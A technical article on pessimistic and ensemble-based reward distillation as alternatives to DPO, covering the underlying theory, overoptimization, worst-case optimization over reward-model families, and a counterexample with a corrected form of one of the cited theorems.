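# Pessimistic and ensemble-based reward distillation for preference optimization

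## Preference optimization, reward distillation and why DPO needs restraint

Pessimistic and ensemble-based reward distillation methods train language models on human judgments of which of two responses is better. They modify direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular technique that turns such judgments into an ordinary supervised learning problem. DPO is simple and takes little compute, but it doesn't limit how far a single judgment can push the model, and training on the same judgments for too long can leave the model worse than it started. Reward distillation sets a limit by having a separate model score the responses and training the language model to reproduce the differences between the scores. The pessimistic and ensemble versions also protect against errors in the scores. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proposed the combination in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward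 Model Distillation*.

### From preference pairs to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, a preferred one $y_w$ (for "winner") and a rejected one $y_l$ (for "loser"). Usually a language model writes both responses, and a person or another model picks the better one. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers, but they carry less information because the label records only which response was preferred, not by how much.

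The usual bridge from labels to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A reward gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1.39 means 80%, and a gap of 4.6 means 99%. DPO uses the fact that predictions depend only on this gap, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

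A reward model is a separate network that scores each response. Developers fit it to the pairs by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$.

With a reward in hand, the next job is to train the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Chasing the reward alone would be reckless, because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it has seen. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before preference training:

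$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The penalty is the reverse KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained policy's own responses, and $\beta$ is its weight. This KL-regularized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

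Substituting $\pi^*$ back in shows why. For a single prompt, the quantity in the outer brackets becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, and since a KL divergence is never negative, this is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds relative to another by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

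The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, which takes far too much computation for text. Developers therefore used reinforcement learning, in which they repeatedly sampled responses from the current policy, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the policy.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both $Z(x)$ and the sampling loop. They solved the formula above for the reward:

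$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels from any reward gap, and gaps are all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. Putting implicit rewards into the maximum-likelihood loss gives the DPO loss, in which $\hat r$ stands for the implicit reward of the policy in training:

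$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

DPO training needs no separate reward model and no fresh samples. Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, weighted by the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected response is better. Incorrectly ranked pairs therefore get the most weight, and the weight on correctly ranked pairs shrinks as the gap in implicit reward grows but never reaches zero.

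To see what the loss does and does not measure, suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 0.02, and let $\beta = 1$ for simplicity.

| Policy | Probability of preferred response | Probability of rejected response | Implicit reward gap | Predicted chance of the label | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| Moderate | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.223 |
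| Collapsed | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 4.61 | 99% | 0.010 |

The moderate policy doubles the preferred response's probability and halves the rejected response's, which is the desired result. The collapsed policy cuts the preferred response to a tenth of its initial probability, yet it has by far the lowest loss of the three. This is because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the collapsed policy cuts the rejected response to a thousandth of its initial probability.

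### Why one label pushes the gap to infinity

Suppose ten annotators compare the two responses and eight pick the same one. If $g$ is the implicit reward gap in favor of the majority's choice, the average loss on this pair is $-0.8 \log \sigma(g) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-g)$, which is smallest when $\sigma(g) = 0.8$, or $g \approx 1.39$. The two dissenting labels keep the optimal gap finite. With only one annotator, the second term disappears and the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(g)$, which keeps falling as $g$ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

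Fisch and colleagues prove this formally in Proposition 1. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. The loss then splits into independent terms, one per pair, and for every positive $\beta$ each term approaches its minimum only as the gap goes to infinity.

In the original objective, $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference by weighting a penalty on everything the policy might produce, but in the DPO loss it only rescales the log ratios of the two responses in the pair. To predict a label with 99% confidence at $\beta = 1$, the policy must shift the odds between the responses by a factor of 99; at $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $99^{10}$, roughly $9 \times 10^{19}$. A larger $\beta$ therefore means less movement for the same loss and can slow the drift considerably, but the loss still has no minimum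 at a finite distance from the reference.

How much this matters for real models depends on whether they can fit each label separately. A real network shares its parameters across all responses, so the label on one pair can conflict with the label on another, and such conflicts act like the dissenting annotators. Fisch and colleagues argue that the idealized case is closer to practice than it looks, because preference datasets often have only one or a few labels per pair. Policies have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs, so they can usually fit every label. This argument is plausible for long training runs but less so for short ones, where the optimizer stops well before it has fitted everything.

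### Where the probability goes

The gap can be infinite even if the policy rarely produces the preferred response. Corollary 1 of the same paper adds the assumption that the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and describes all the policies that minimize the DPO loss. These policies give rejected responses a probability of zero in the limit, but they can give each preferred response any probability above zero, even one in a billion. The remaining probability can go to text that appears nowhere in the data, and the loss is the same whether that text is excellent or gibberish.

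Probabilities sum to one, so whenever both responses of a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. The experiments in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed such a shift toward responses outside the data. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect it in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from a second objective, which penalizes departures from the reference policy only on responses in the dataset. The best policies under this objective move probability to high-reward responses that carry no penalty. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those inside it, then every response in the data, including the preferred ones, ends up with at most $1/e$, about 37%, of its reference probability. This condition is mild, because the data contains two responses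 per prompt and the number outside it is practically endless.

Fisch and colleagues also illustrate the drift with a toy bag-of-words policy, which gives each word a weight and ignores word order. If the preferred response is "a good short summary" and the rejected one is "a bad short summary", the shared words cancel, so each training step only raises the weight of "good" and lowers the weight of "bad". The most probable four-word output becomes "good good good good". The probability of the preferred response falls toward zero because it needs three other words, and "good" takes probability from them.

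The preferred sentence's probability rises before it falls. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, equal initial weights and $\beta = 1$, it has about doubled when the reward gap reaches 1.39, and it keeps rising until the gap is near 12. By a gap of 20 it has dropped to about 8% of its starting value. Fisch and colleagues prove only that an upper bound on the probability declines at every step. They also find that the decay is faster when the two responses are similar. This makes early stopping an awkward remedy, because a stopping point that protects similar pairs may be too early for pairs that differ a lot.

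Large models show the same pattern, though less starkly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and found that the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses could both fall while the gap between them widened. Pipano and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for four passes over paired summaries of Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. Quality also fell. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Researchers call this overoptimization, meaning that the training objective or the learned reward keeps improving while true quality declines. The comparison covers one model and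 one dataset, with $\beta$ at 0.01, so the exact percentages may not carry over, but the direction matches what the theory predicts.

### Reward distillation: a finite target

If the problem is a target at infinity, an obvious repair is to put the target somewhere finite. Fisch and colleagues do this by bringing back the separate reward model that DPO had removed. They first train a reward model on the preference data and then train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match the reward model's gaps. They call this reward model distillation, after the older practice of training one network to imitate another's outputs. The loss is a squared error:

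$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\big(\,[\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)] - [r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\,\big)^{2}\Big],$$

where $\hat r$ is again the policy's implicit reward, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\rho$ is the distribution from which the prompts and pairs come. The pairs need no labels, since the reward model supplies the comparison, and swapping the two responses changes nothing.

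Training is almost as simple as in DPO. The reward model can score the whole dataset once, in advance and in parallel, which is much faster than generating new text, and the policy then trains on these fixed scores. The reward model can also be larger than the policy, because it isn't needed after training. Two other groups independently arrived at the same squared loss in 2024. An earlier method, identity preference optimization (IPO), is the special case in which the preferred response always has reward 1 and the rejected one reward 0.

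In the numerical example, suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 1.39 higher than the other. The squared loss is then 1.92 for the reference policy, zero for the moderate policy and about 10.4 for the collapsed one. Overshooting now increases the loss, and the gradient vanishes once the policy's gap matches the reward model's. This also stops the drift that would otherwise keep lowering the preferred response's probability. In the bag-of-words case, training would stop with the preferred sentence at twice its original probability.

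One pair on its own still leaves a good deal open. A policy that gave the two responses probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0001 would have the right ratio too, and a loss of zero. What fixes the actual level of the probabilities is comparison with everything else the policy could produce, and this is why Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues demands so much of the data. The theorem assumes that

- the reward is deterministic and finite for every response;
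- the reference policy gives every possible response a probability above zero;
- the distribution $\rho$ covers every prompt of interest together with every possible pair of responses.

Then any policy that minimizes the distillation loss over all possible policies also maximizes the KL-regularized objective for that reward, for any value of $\beta$. The closed-form solution $\pi^*$ matches every reward gap, so its loss is zero. Any other minimizer must also have zero loss, so it must agree with $\pi^*$ on the probability ratio of every pair of responses. Since both distributions sum to one, they must be the same.

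The argument does not require the reward to come from a Bradley-Terry model, so any finite scoring rule works. But no real dataset comes near the third condition. Fisch and colleagues suggest reusing the preference data for distillation, which typically has two responses per prompt. On such data, a policy can reach zero loss and still differ from $\pi^*$ on everything the pairs leave out. They prove a more modest result for a single pair. For any given probability of the preferred response, the distillation loss is smallest when the rejected response has a specific probability above zero, whereas DPO would push that probability to zero.

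The reward model that supplies the finite target trains on the same single labels, often with the same Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes its scores toward infinity just as it does DPO's implicit rewards. But developers can regularize the reward model, stop its training early or choose a different kind of model without changing the policy. Whenever they stop training, its scores are finite, so the resulting preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Fisch and colleagues also cite earlier findings that separately trained reward models are more accurate, and generalize better, than the implicit rewards DPO learns.

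### When the target is wrong

Distillation also transfers the reward model's errors to the policy. If annotators happened to favor long answers in the sample, the reward model may learn to reward length, and perfect distillation would then produce the optimal policy for that flawed reward. In the closed-form solution, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the reward gap between two responses multiplies their odds by $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ an error of 1 shifts the odds by the same factor of 22,000 as before. A finite target prevents the runaway but does not correct these errors.

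Pessimism, the standard answer to unreliable estimates, comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose well from a fixed record of past decisions without new trials. It means choosing by a low but plausible estimate of each option's reward instead of the best estimate. Suppose a reward model scores one response at 0.60 and another at 0.65. Responses similar to the first were common in the training data, so its true reward very probably lies between 0.55 and 0.65. The second is unlike anything in the data, and its true reward could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.05. Choosing by the best estimate picks the second response, while pessimism picks the first because 0.55 is higher than 0.25.

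If the second response really is worth 0.65 or more, the pessimistic choice misses the better option. With only two candidates, it is hard to say which mistake is worse. The case for pessimism becomes strong when there are many candidates, because the highest score then tends to belong to a poorly known option whose score was inflated by chance error.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) contains a clean illustration. One option always pays 1/2. The others pay 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so each is worth 1/4 on average. Let the record hold 990 trials of the good option and a single trial of each of ten bad ones. The chance that at least one bad option shows a perfect score of 1 is 94%, and a chooser who goes by the average score will then pick it. The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty from each option's average that shrinks with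 the number of trials $N(a)$:

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of options and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of error. With $\delta = 1/1000$, the good option keeps a score of 0.43, while the lucky one drops from 1 to about −1.24. More data on the good option would not have rescued the naive rule. The paper proves that going by averages can lose a constant amount even when the best option makes up more than 90% of a record of any size from 500 trials up.

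Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the reason the penalty works in two lines. Let $R(a)$ be the true reward of an option and $R^-(a)$ a lower bound on it, let $a^*$ be the best option, and let $\hat a$ be the option with the highest lower bound. Then $R(\hat a) \ge R^-(\hat a) \ge R^-(a^*)$, and therefore

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

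If the bounds are valid, the loss from choosing pessimistically is at most the amount by which the bound underrates the best option. Errors about the other options do not affect this limit, however large they are, whereas a chooser who trusts point estimates is vulnerable to the worst error among all the options. The same inequality holds with any other option in place of $a^*$, so the pessimist does nearly as well as any option that the data describe well.

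Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this protection does little harm to performance when the data come from near-optimal behavior, because the poorly covered choices are then mostly inferior. It does much more harm when the best choice is one that hardly anyone has tried. Preference data for language models could fit either case, because they lack almost every possible response, including awful ones and some superb ones.

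Applying this to language models requires an estimate of how uncertain a reward is, which a single reward model's score doesn't provide. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were the first to study ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization when language models are trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained several reward models on the same data from different random starts, then scored each response by either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules came from earlier work in optimization and machine learning. Fisch and colleagues cite this study among several on reward ensembles in online reinforcement learning, and they apply such ensembles to distillation, where the policy trains on fixed pairs of responses and doesn't sample its own.

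## Maximizing the worst case over a family of reward models

With several reward models available, pessimism means choosing the policy whose lowest grade across the models is as high as possible. Fisch and colleagues collect the reward models they regard as plausible in a family $\mathcal{S} = \{r_1, \dots, r_k\}$ and look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r_i \in \mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_i(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

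where $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts.

The first two terms give the advantage, the amount by which the policy's average reward exceeds the reference policy's. The third is the usual reverse KL penalty, which is the same for every reward model in the family. For each policy, the minimum selects the reward model that gives it the smallest advantage. The policy's worst-case score is that advantage minus the penalty, and the maximum selects the policy with the highest worst-case score. This is like a game in which an opponent sees the policy and then chooses the reward model that grades it. If the family has only one member, the second term is constant, and the problem is the ordinary KL-regularized one.

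The opponent here changes how responses are graded. In distributionally robust methods, such as the one in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026), the opponent changes the data distribution instead.

### Why reward is measured against the reference policy

Preference labels determine only the differences between rewards, so the overall level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Suppose one model scores two responses 3 and 2, and another scores them 10 and 12. A minimum over the models' raw average scores would come from the first model for every policy, so the second model's opposite ranking would have no effect.

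Subtracting the reference policy's average reward fixes this. If the reference policy produces the two responses equally often, its average reward is 2.5 under the first model and 11 under the second, and the scores become (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 1). Each model now gives some policies a lower average score than the other model does. Subtracting the average separately for each prompt also removes constants that vary from prompt to prompt.

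Differences in scale between the reward models remain. If one model's reward gaps are all twice another's, it gives any policy twice the advantage over the reference, so it doesn't affect the minimum when the policy improves on the reference. Leaving that model out is reasonable if its wider gaps come from overfitting to single labels, but less so if they are correct.

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) subtract a baseline for the same reason in a closely related max-min problem. Their theory allows any baseline policy that the data cover, and they use the distribution of preferred responses in their experiments. Fisch and colleagues chose the reference policy as their baseline for simplicity, but could have used another.

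This choice guarantees that, if the true reward is in the family, the exact solution is never worse than the reference policy in true reward. The reference policy has zero advantage over itself under every reward model and zero KL penalty, so its worst-case score is exactly 0. The best policy must score at least as high, so its advantage under every member of the family is at least $\beta$ times its reverse KL. In some cases that advantage is zero, so the objective doesn't guarantee the "large advantage" under every member that Fisch and colleagues describe.

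### Too few rewards or too many

The guarantee covers only rewards in the family. A small family may contain nothing close to the true reward, in which case the policy is protected against the wrong errors. In a very rich family, some member will penalize any change to the policy. Suppose the family contains both a reward $r$ and its negative $-r$. A policy's advantage over the reference under $-r$ is the negative of its advantage under $r$, so the smaller of the two is never above zero. After the KL penalty, every policy except the reference has a negative score, so training cannot improve on the reference.

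Fisch and colleagues conclude that the family should be the smallest that contains a reasonable approximation of the true reward. This is good advice but hard to follow, because nobody knows the true reward and a developer can't easily tell whether a family is large enough.

### Theorem 2: from the worst case to forward KL

By Theorem 2 of Fisch and colleagues, the max-min problem over all policies can be solved by comparing only $k$ candidates, one for each reward model in the family. For each member $r_i$, let $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r_i/\beta)$ be the policy that is optimal for that reward alone. According to the theorem, whichever of these policies has the lowest forward KL from the reference policy, averaged over prompts, also solves the max-min problem, for any $\beta > 0$.

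The proof begins by exchanging the maximum and the minimum. Writing $A_r(\pi)$ for the advantage of $\pi$ under reward $r$, and leaving the average over prompts implicit, the exchange replaces

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} \big[A_r(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} \max_{\pi} \big[A_r(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

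The inner problem is now easy, because the reward is fixed and the closed-form solution applies. The best policy is $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and its average reward minus the penalty is $\beta \log Z_r$, where $Z_r$ is the rescaling constant. Including the baseline, the inner maximum is

$$\beta \log Z_r - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)].$$

The next step writes the reward in terms of its own optimal policy, as in the derivation of DPO: $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_r$. Averaging both sides over the reference policy's responses gives

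$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_r) + \beta \log Z_r.$$

Substituting this into the previous expression cancels the two $\log Z_r$ terms and leaves $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_r)$. The whole problem has become

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{S}}\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

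The original penalty is a reverse KL, but a forward KL appears because the baseline is an average over the reference policy's responses. With a different baseline policy, the same algebra gives a different term. Liu and colleagues obtain the average negative log-probability of the baseline's responses, which is an ordinary supervised loss for imitating those responses.

Multiplied by $\beta$, the forward KL is the highest score a policy could reach if the reward $r$ were known in advance. Theorem 2 therefore selects the member of the family for which this score is lowest.

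### The exchange needs a convex family

Every step after the first is exact. The first step exchanges the max and the min, which can change the value. In the original order, the policy is fixed first and the worst reward model for it is chosen second. After the exchange, the reward model is fixed first and the policy is optimized for it. The min-max value is therefore at least as high as the max-min value, and it can be strictly higher.

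Fisch and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) justify the exchange by saying that the objective is linear in the reward and convex in the policy. The objective is actually concave in the policy, as a maximization needs, so this slip does no harm. But linearity in the reward helps only if the opponent may also choose rewards that lie between the members of the family. The family must therefore be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Fisch and colleagues state the theorem for a finite family, which is never convex if it contains two or more different rewards.

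Related work does impose such a condition. Liu and colleagues assume that their class of rewards is compact, which means closed and bounded when each reward is described by finitely many numbers. They also assume that for any two rewards in the class and any weighting, the class contains a single reward whose objective value is no higher than the weighted average of theirs for every policy. Convex classes, such as reward models that are linear in fixed features, satisfy this second condition. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), which develops a pessimistic method against reward hacking, also puts regularity conditions on its rewards before making the exchange. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), which belongs to the wider theory of sequential decisions, requires a convex and compact set when the rewards are uncertain.

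### A counterexample

An example with two responses shows that the missing condition matters. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/2, $\beta = 1$, and the family consists of the rewards $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which rank the two responses in opposite order.

A policy that gives the first response probability $p$ has an advantage of $p - \tfrac12$ under the first model and $\tfrac12 - p$ under the second. The smaller of these is $-|p - \tfrac12|$, so the worst-case score is

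$$-\big|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big| - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Neither term can be positive, and both are zero only at $p = \tfrac12$. The reference policy is therefore the unique solution, with a score of 0.

Theorem 2 gives a different answer. The optimal policy for the first reward alone has probabilities $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$ and $0.27$, and the optimal policy for the second has them swapped. Both have a forward KL of 0.12 from the reference policy, so either satisfies the theorem. But the first policy has an advantage of −0.23 under the second reward model, and the KL penalty subtracts another 0.11, for a worst-case score of about −0.34. The second policy has the same worst-case score, so both are worse than leaving the model untrained. Fisch and colleagues explain the forward KL term as a safeguard against policies with a low or negative advantage under some member, but here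 both policies that satisfy the theorem have a negative advantage under one of the two reward models.

The proof's exchange of max and min is also invalid, because the max-min value is 0 and the min-max value over the two rewards is 0.12. The failure doesn't depend on the tie between the two policies. If the second reward is $(0, 0.9)$ instead, the theorem selects that reward's policy outright, with a worst-case score of −0.30, while the reference policy is still the best, with a score of 0.

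### The solution uses a weighted average

A simple fact about minimums repairs the theorem. The smallest of $k$ numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average, since no average is below the smallest number and putting all the weight on that number reaches it. Let $w$ be a list of $k$ nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and let $r_w = \sum_i w_i r_i$ be the averaged reward. Because the advantage is linear in the reward,

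$$\min_{i} A_{r_i}(\pi) = \min_{w} \sum_{i} w_i A_{r_i}(\pi) = \min_{w} A_{r_w}(\pi).$$

Letting the opponent choose any weighted average doesn't change any policy's worst-case score. But the opponent now chooses from a convex and compact set, so the exchange is valid, and the rest of the derivation goes through with $r_w$ in place of $r$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{i} \big[A_{r_i}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] = \min_{w}\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_w), \qquad \pi_w \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i\Big).$$

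Equality of the two values doesn't by itself prove that $\pi_w$ solves the original problem. The rest of the proof uses an argument that Liu and colleagues give for their own objective, which also applies here. When the two values are equal, any solution of the max-min problem must also be optimal against the opponent's best choice of reward. The KL penalty makes that optimal policy unique, so the solution must be $\pi_w$.

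Theorem 2 is thus correct for a family that includes all weighted averages of its members. In the counterexample, the opponent's best choice is equal weights, which give the flat reward $(0.5, 0.5)$ and therefore the reference policy. In general, the solution is the reference policy exactly when a single set of weights makes the averaged reward equal across the responses to each prompt. The warning about rich families can therefore apply even to a family with only two members.

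The average is usually informative. For example, suppose we add a third response, keep the reference policy uniform and $\beta = 1$, and have the two models score A, B and C as $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 2, 0)$. The models rank A and B in opposite orders, but both rank C last.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Advantage under model 1 | Advantage under model 2 | KL penalty | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
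| Reference | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal for model 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Optimal for model 2 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Optimal for the average | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The averaged reward is $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$. Its policy moves probability away from C, which is an improvement under both models, and does not favor A or B. The policies that Theorem 2 would choose favor one of the two and again do worse than the reference policy, even though it is possible to improve on that policy under both models.

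The two advantages in the last row are equal, as is typical. If one member with positive weight gave the policy a larger advantage than another, the opponent could lower the score by shifting weight from the first to the second. At the solution, all members with positive weight therefore give the same advantage, and the rest give at least as much.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction while a model generates text. Its rewards represent different aims, such as helpfulness and safety, instead of different guesses about one aim. At each step, the method samples several candidate blocks of text from the reference policy, searches for the worst-case weights, and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value. The search for weights takes little compute because it is a convex problem with only as many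 variables as there are rewards. The method doesn't subtract a baseline, so its weights equalize the expected rewards themselves. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar equivalence between max-min and a convex search over weights for decisions made over many steps.

### When a single member is enough

Theorem 2 does give the right answer for some finite families. One example is the earlier setup of two responses, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, but with rewards $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. Both reward models rank the first response higher and differ only in the size of the gap.

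The advantages are now $2(p - \tfrac12)$ and $p - \tfrac12$. For any policy that favors the better response, the model with the gap of 1 gives the lower advantage, so the problem reduces to optimizing for that model alone. The solution gives the first response a probability of 0.73 and has a worst-case score of 0.12. The policy for the gap of 2 would raise the probability to 0.88 but score only 0.05, because its larger KL penalty offsets most of its advantage under the model with the gap of 1. Selecting by forward KL also favors the policy for the smaller gap, which has a divergence of 0.12, compared with 0.43 for the larger.

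This example also shows how pessimism differs from plain averaging. An ensemble with equal weights fixed in advance would give a target gap of 1.5, while the worst case puts all the weight on the gap of 1.

The policy $\pi_j$ that is optimal for member $r_j$ is also the solution to the worst-case problem if its advantage under every other member is at least as large as under $r_j$. Its worst-case score is then its score under $r_j$. No other policy scores higher under $r_j$, and a policy's worst-case score can't exceed its score under $r_j$, so no other policy has a higher worst-case score. With two responses, the member with the smallest gap meets this condition whenever all members agree on which response is better. When they disagree, the solution is the reference policy and the theorem fails.

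How often the condition holds in practice depends on why the reward models differ. If they differ mainly in confidence, the most cautious one may well be enough. If one rewards long answers and another rewards short ones, the solution will probably require an average. The loss that Fisch and colleagues train builds on the finite version, since it pulls the policy toward the single member it matches best. That loss could still work well despite the gap in the proof, but good results wouldn't show that the policy is optimal in the worst case.

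### One minimum for all prompts, or one for each

Fisch and colleagues take the minimum over reward models outside the average over prompts, so the same reward model scores the policy on every prompt. The minimum could instead be taken separately for each prompt, or even for each response. Grand-Clément discusses the same distinction in general decision problems, where a prompt corresponds to a state and a response to an action. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the worst case can be chosen independently for each state, and sa-rectangular if it can be chosen independently for each state-action pair.

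Letting the opponent choose a reward model separately for each prompt gives it more options, so the worst-case score can only fall or stay the same. Consider two equally common prompts with two responses each, again with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$. On the first prompt, model 1 scores the first response 2 higher than the second, and model 2 scores the first response 1 lower than the second. On the second prompt, the two models' score differences are swapped.

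- With one minimum for all prompts, the worst-case weights are equal. The averaged gap is 0.5 on both prompts, and the solution gives the first response a probability of 0.62 each time.
- With a minimum for each prompt, the opponent always picks the model that objects to the change. The solution is the reference policy on both prompts.

Whether to take a single minimum over all prompts or a separate one for each depends on what one believes about the reward models' errors. A single minimum fits the assumption that one reward model, or one fixed average of them, is right everywhere. A minimum per prompt allows for a model that is reliable on cooking questions and unreliable on legal ones. That seems closer to how reward models fail, but it leaves much less room for improvement. Son and colleagues go further and recompute the weights for each prompt and each block of text. Fisch and colleagues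 take the minimum in their training loss once per mini-batch (the small group of examples used for one update), which falls between one minimum for all prompts and one for each.

The minimum per response is the simplest to compute. It gives each response the lowest score in the ensemble, $r_{\min}(x,y) = \min_i r_i(x,y)$, and treats $r_{\min}$ as an ordinary reward. Coste and colleagues used this rule in reinforcement learning. The rule needs no convexity assumption, because without a baseline the worst score of a response does not depend on the policy. Grand-Clément gives the corresponding result for sa-rectangular sets.

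The drawback is that the solution again depends on raw scores, including any constant added to all of a model's scores, which preference labels can't determine. In the counterexample, the lowest scores of the two responses are $(0, 0)$, so the solution is the reference policy. Adding 1 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but its rewards become $(1, 2)$, the lowest scores become $(1, 0)$, and the solution becomes the first model's policy, $(0.73, 0.27)$. Subtracting 1 instead makes the lowest scores $(-1, 0)$, and the solution becomes the second model's policy.

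Each model's scores need to be centered before taking the minimum, for example by subtracting their average under the reference policy. Subtracting a baseline from $r_{\min}$ afterward doesn't help, because that only shifts a single reward by a constant. In the counterexample, the centered scores are $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ whatever constant the second model adds, so the solution is always the reference policy. PEPO, a 2026 method that combines several DPO policies, also centers its rewards.

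Centering removes the arbitrary constants, but we still have to choose a baseline, and that choice matters at every level. Suppose the baseline in the counterexample is a policy that always gives the first response, while the KL penalty still refers to the uniform reference policy. The two advantages become $p - 1$ and $1 - p$, so the first model always gives the worst case, and the solution moves from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.73, 0.27)$.

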